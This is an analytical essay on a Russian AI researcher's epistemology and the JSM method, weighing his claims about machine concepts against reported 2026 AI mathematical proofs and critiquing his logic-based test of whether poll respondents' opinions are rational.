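Lean is a symbolic system of the kind Finn favours, but it only checks a proof that someone or something else has found, so the objection that Lean did the logical work is weak. A better objection is that proving theorems is deduction, and Finn has always said that research involves more than that. A finished proof does contain only deductive steps, but mathematicians searching for one also guess at intermediate results, borrow ideas from similar problems and drop approaches that seem hopeless. Finn had these activities in mind when he told Morozov that deduction was not enough.

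His prediction about theory also holds up poorly. The proofs did not depend on a general theory of intelligence, and it would be odd to deny that they are qualitatively new. A defender could say that Finn was talking about technology, and that the models of 2026 are improved versions of the language models that existed in 2021. But if an improvement can include going from imperfect school algebra to the Riemann hypothesis, the prediction rules out almost nothing.

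The proofs do not affect the claim about causes, because mathematical proofs are not about causes in Finn's sense. It is less clear whether they affect the claim about concepts. Moshkovitz's remark suggests that OpenAI's system did more than rearrange familiar methods. But a construction can be new without giving mathematicians a new concept, for example if it works for one proof and has no other use.

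The best defence of Finn starts from the partner system. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis and Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, so people supplied both problems. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. This work was interactive, and Finn's third premise is only that concepts need an interactive mode. However, in his own account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge adds that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A machine that begins as an assistant and ends up ahead of its partner does more than Finn's description of the partnership suggests.

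It also isn't decisive that people chose the problems. Fermat's Last Theorem was more than 350 years old when Andrew Wiles proved it, and nobody concludes that he only carried out instructions. But choosing a good problem does take initiative, one of the five things on Finn's list, and neither proof is evidence that machines have it.

Finn also has some support from mathematicians. On 11 September 2026, before either proof came out, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They mean understanding in the everyday sense of seeing why something is true, which is closer to what Finn calls reason. A proof of 17 million lines illustrates their worry, because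 no one can read it through. Even the shorter version posted five days later, which Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has 76,000 lines.

The medallists' point about what mathematics is for supports Finn's wish that AI should explain things, but not the limits he places on what machines can do. A proof that nobody has yet understood may still contain ideas that people will understand later.

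### Can anyone test for a new concept?

Whether Finn's view holds up depends on what would count as a machine forming a concept, and Finn gave Morozov no criterion. He has written about the logical structure of concepts, which Tarasov discusses in his review of the 2021 book, but describing that structure doesn't tell us how to determine whether a person or a machine has formed a concept.

If the criterion is that no person took part, no machine will ever meet it, because people build the machines and write the texts they learn from. People don't meet it either, since even Black learned his chemistry from teachers and books and started with an idea of heat that other people had given him.

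Finn might instead require an explanation of how the concept arose. This would fit his comments on Go and art, where he wanted a law and not just a result. But nobody can state the law by which Black separated heat from temperature, and Finn holds that intuition and imagination resist formalisation in people. Black would therefore fail this test too, so it cannot show that people have something machines lack.

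That leaves judging the concept by its use. Researchers could ask whether a system has introduced a notion that was not in its material, defined it exactly, and used it to explain or predict things that were previously obscure. Heat capacity, the amount of heat needed to warm a body by one degree, would pass easily because it explains why equal weights of hot water and cold mercury, when mixed, do not settle halfway between their starting temperatures. It would be a poor test for a language model, though, because the concept will already be in the model's training texts, and a fair test needs a concept that nobody has had before.

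New mathematics can provide such cases, and experts can examine them. Finn's claim about concepts might be falsified, in Popper's sense, if specialists found a general idea in a machine's proof, could not trace it to any person's suggestion or earlier paper, and started using it on other problems. The construction in OpenAI's proof is an obvious place to look for such an idea.

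## What role does Finn give intelligent systems in society?

Finn expects intelligent systems to help people think, and he bases his hopes for society on that. He told Morozov that AI should imitate and strengthen the activity by which people gain knowledge. *Начала точной эпистемологии и искусственный интеллект* (Principles of Exact Epistemology and Artificial Intelligence), the abstract of a 2018 seminar talk that is evidently Finn's, adds that AI should strengthen rational behaviour, so he has decisions in mind as well as research.

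Finn's logic of argumentation suggests how a system could support a decision. Finn and Mikheyenkova (2022) set out the basic form of this logic in *Анализ рациональности мнений и объективизация опроса* (Analysis of the Rationality of Opinions and Objectification of the Poll). Maria Mikheyenkova (also spelled Mikheenkova), his co-author on sociological work, edited his 2011 book.

Suppose a town council is considering a tram line, and somebody claims it would reduce traffic. A councillor may have arguments for the claim, arguments against it, both or neither, and the logic assigns a different value to each of the four cases. The number and strength of the arguments make no difference, so one weak objection is enough to turn an accepted claim into a disputed one. Such a system can show councillors where they disagree and where they have no arguments either way, but in this basic form it can't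 determine which argument should win.

### Intellectualization and digitalization

By 2020 Finn was distinguishing intellectualization, the spread of tools for producing knowledge, from digitalization. He counts intellectualization as culture and digitalization as civilization. Many German and Russian writers have used these terms to separate a society's intellectual and spiritual life from its technical equipment. Finn seems to follow them, since he also calls science an essential aspect of culture.

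A hospital that scans its paper records has digitalized them. If its doctors then use the records to form and test hypotheses about a disease, that is intellectualization. Finn would regard the scanning as a necessary technical part of the process. But if he is right, a government can't measure its progress in AI by counting computers or online services, because a country could have many of both and still learn nothing new from them. He told Morozov that existing tools solve so many practical problems that people may imagine a golden age of AI has begun.

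The third book has "information society" in its title, and Finn's 2020 references include *Theories of the Information Society* by the British sociologist Frank Webster. Webster doubts that more information is enough to create a new kind of society, which is close to Finn's complaint about digitalization.

The contrast is harder to apply now than when Finn drew it. He would class a language model as an AI system, not an intelligent system, yet such models have since produced new mathematics. Language models seem to be part of intellectualization if it means spreading the tools that produce knowledge. If it means spreading only tools that reason as Finn describes, his definition of culture includes his preference for his own kind of program.

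### Decree 490 and basic research

On 10 October 2019 President Vladimir Putin issued Decree 490, which approved a national strategy for developing AI in Russia up to 2030. Finn told Morozov that the decree made it even more important for developers to recognize that machines carry out the work of understanding but only support reason. He later pointed out that the decree calls for support for fundamental research in AI.

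He wants that research to come before the products. Otherwise, he warned, the results will be purely applied. He also said that researchers at Stanford and IBM had named three areas of growth for AI in 2019: partner human-machine systems, a general theory of reasoning that includes machine learning, and robots able to make decisions.

In the interview, Finn criticized IT specialists only in general terms, without naming any Russian laboratory or company. His use of the decree also has a gap, because a state can support fundamental research without supporting research on reasoning. The mathematics of neural networks is fundamental research too. The decree therefore supports his case against people who want only products, but not against scientists who want to study something other than reasoning.

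Some Russian scientists would set different priorities. In March 2024 the presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences heard a paper on AI and technological sovereignty. The resulting article proposes economic efficiency as the main test of whether Russia needs to develop its own AI solutions. Finn's kind of basic research would be hard to justify by that test, at least in the short run.

### What makes people act

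Finn and his colleagues have long applied the JSM method to sociology. The first experiments took place in 1997 and 1998, according to *The JSM-method in qualitative sociological research* (Klimova, Mikheenkova and Finn, 2016). Mikheyenkova and others had already presented a paper on sociological uses of the method at a workshop in Budapest in August 1996.

Finn and Mikheyenkova (2011), in *Plausible reasoning for the problems of cognitive sociology*, apply the usual steps of the method to find what determines people's behaviour and to predict how an individual will behave. Deduction has a separate use, which is to recognise whether a respondent's opinion is rational. (Cognitive sociology studies how social life affects the way people think and make decisions.)

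They see this as an alternative to statistics. In 2009 they had written about "quantophrenia", a word the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin used for an obsession with measuring. Mikheyenkova is milder in *On the Approach to Intelligent Data Analysis in the Social Sciences*. She accepts that statistical methods work well for mass phenomena, but finds them of little use for studying the motives of individuals and small groups.

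Her article describes a study of political and civic activity, which she and her colleagues carried out with the Academy's Institute of Sociology. They recorded three sorts of information about each respondent:

- personal characteristics, such as social status, values and biography
- opinions about society and the respondent's own place in it
- the place where the respondent lived, including the status of the city, local incomes and cultural life

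People who took part in political actions were the positive cases. The researchers contrasted them with members of public organisations who stayed out of politics, people who helped others individually, and people who did none of these things. The program searched for the largest sets of features that respondents shared, and the sociologists treated each set as the core of a social type. Features shared by only some people within a type defined its subtypes.

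The main finding is that political activists consistently regarded themselves, but not others, as actors in society. Civic activists saw citizens generally as actors and said they were ready to join them in solving social problems. Mikheyenkova calls the political activists' attitude a "leader" ideology and thinks it damages civil dialogue.

She also found that region strongly affected how people took part, and she warns against mistaking a feature of the place for a feature of the person. This is a sensible warning for any system used to find the causes of behaviour. If most activists in a study come from rich cities, a program may include personal wealth in its explanation, even though some of them are poor.

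The strength of the evidence is unclear because Mikheyenkova doesn't report how many people took part, how many each hypothesis covered, or how well the hypotheses predicted behaviour. All the political activists represented "systemic" parties, which work within Russia's official political system, so the leader ideology might be specific to these parties and not typical of political activists in general.

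The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Mikheyenkova thinks that political authorities pass the leader ideology down to the activists. If so, people may acquire it through party work, which would make it a result of their activity rather than a determinant of it. The program can find that activists share an attitude, but somebody has to find out whether the attitude or the activism came first.

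A second study compared people who volunteered through their employers with people who volunteered independently. The two groups had similar backgrounds and similarly high trust in other people. Mikheyenkova also reports considerable movement between "systemic" and "non-systemic" civic activists, which she takes as a sign that their values do not conflict. She says this effect is difficult to detect statistically, but that seems doubtful, since researchers could ask people which groups they had belonged to and count the answers.

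### Testing whether opinions are rational

The second use of the method is riskier for the people it is applied to. Finn and Mikheyenkova (2022) describe an opinion poll as a meeting between the sociologist's theoretical intelligence and the respondents' common-sense intelligence. This description places the sociologist above the respondents.

To run the test, the researcher chooses a topic and a list of statements about it. Respondents answer each statement with "yes", "no", "both yes and no" or "don't know", which correspond to the four situations in the tram example. An opinion is a complete set of answers, so *n* statements allow 4ⁿ possible opinions. The researcher also writes down a set of logical links between the statements, called Σ. A respondent whose opinion is consistent with Σ counts as rational. Finn and Mikheyenkova write that respondents whose opinions are inconsistent with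 Σ think illogically and irrationally, or do not take their role as respondents seriously.

They measure the consistency of the whole poll by dividing the number of different opinions consistent with Σ by the number of different opinions respondents gave. They stop recruiting when new respondents no longer produce new opinions, and call the resulting sample representative in a logical, not a statistical, sense. Ten statements allow more than a million possible opinions, so recruitment for a long questionnaire could take a long time to reach this point.

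An invented poll about the tram line shows how the test can go wrong. It has two statements and one link: anyone who answers "yes" to the first must answer "yes" to the second. The link rules out three of the sixteen possible opinions. A hundred people reply:

| The tram would reduce traffic | The tram would make the town's air cleaner | People | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60 | Rational |
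| No | No | 25 | Rational |
| Don't know | Don't know | 10 | Rational |
| Yes | No | 5 | Irrational |

The poll scores three out of four, or 75%, although 95% of the people passed. The formula counts opinions, so an opinion held by one person affects the score as much as an opinion held by sixty.

The verdict on the last five people is a more serious matter. Suppose they know that the trams would get their electricity from an old coal-fired power station in the town. They would reasonably expect less traffic and dirtier air, and would fail the test because they know something the researcher left out.

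Finn and Mikheyenkova partly anticipate this. They concede that formal methods cannot settle whether Σ describes all the links between the statements. That concession covers missing links, which let some confused respondents pass, but not false links, which make sensible respondents fail, as in the tram poll. The formal checks require only that the links do not contradict one another and that they rule something out, and the false link meets both conditions. Finn and Mikheyenkova say that Σ takes account of objective knowledge, but this assumes that the researcher has such knowledge.

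Finn and Mikheyenkova are more open about another difficulty, the choice of logic. A respondent may answer "don't know" because he lacks information or because the statement makes no sense to him, and different logics treat these cases differently. They report that the choice of logic can substantially change both the verdict on an individual and the score for the whole poll. They recommend one group of logics for testing whether people think logically and another for testing how well informed they are. This is reasonable, but it means that "irrational" describes a person's answers relative to a particular logic and set of links.

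Their method contains a possible remedy, since it allows for polls in which respondents have their own arguments for and against each statement. If the researcher asked for those arguments, the five people could mention the power station, and the researcher could correct the link. Finn and Mikheyenkova also want specialists in the subject to work with logicians and check the formal tools against experience. But they don't say what should happen when a respondent's argument shows that Σ is wrong.

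They also do not discuss what could happen if someone used the test outside research. A government could write the links so that the test classified its critics as irrational, and the formal checks would not prevent this. An employer could do the same with a staff survey.

### Teaching the humanities

A sociologist who uses the JSM method has to decide how to describe people, when two people count as similar, which links to put in Σ and which logic to use. A humanities student who has never studied logic will find this difficult. In 2010 Finn and Mikheyenkova produced a Russian-language introduction to logic and data analysis for sociologists, which suggests that they expect users to understand the reasoning behind a program's results.

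Finn's third book also contains theses on education, which Tarasov "reconsiders" at the end of his 2021 review. The review's abstract does not list them, but Tarasov recommends plausible reasoning there for engineering as well as the humanities. He also adapts Howard Gardner's hexagon, a diagram of how the cognitive sciences are related, to show where AI fits among them. He mentions no disagreement with Finn in the abstract.

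### Responsibility and loss of control

Mikheyenkova writes that people are responsible for final decisions and therefore need results they can interpret and explain. This fits Finn's idea of a partner system, but she makes the point in an article she wrote alone, so it should not be credited to him.

Morozov told Finn that people control AI for now because they can cut off its power, and then imagined a robot that recharges itself. Finn replied only to the question of whether such a robot would be intelligent and did not discuss control.

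He said nothing elsewhere in the interview about harm, unemployment, surveillance, responsibility or loss of human control. The 2018 abstract and the 2022 article with Mikheyenkova do not discuss these subjects either. All three are mainly about what intelligence is and how to formalise reasoning, so these omissions are poor evidence of what Finn thinks about the dangers of AI. The 2001 book is more likely to contain his views, since its annotation mentions the social consequences of using intelligent systems in the humanities.
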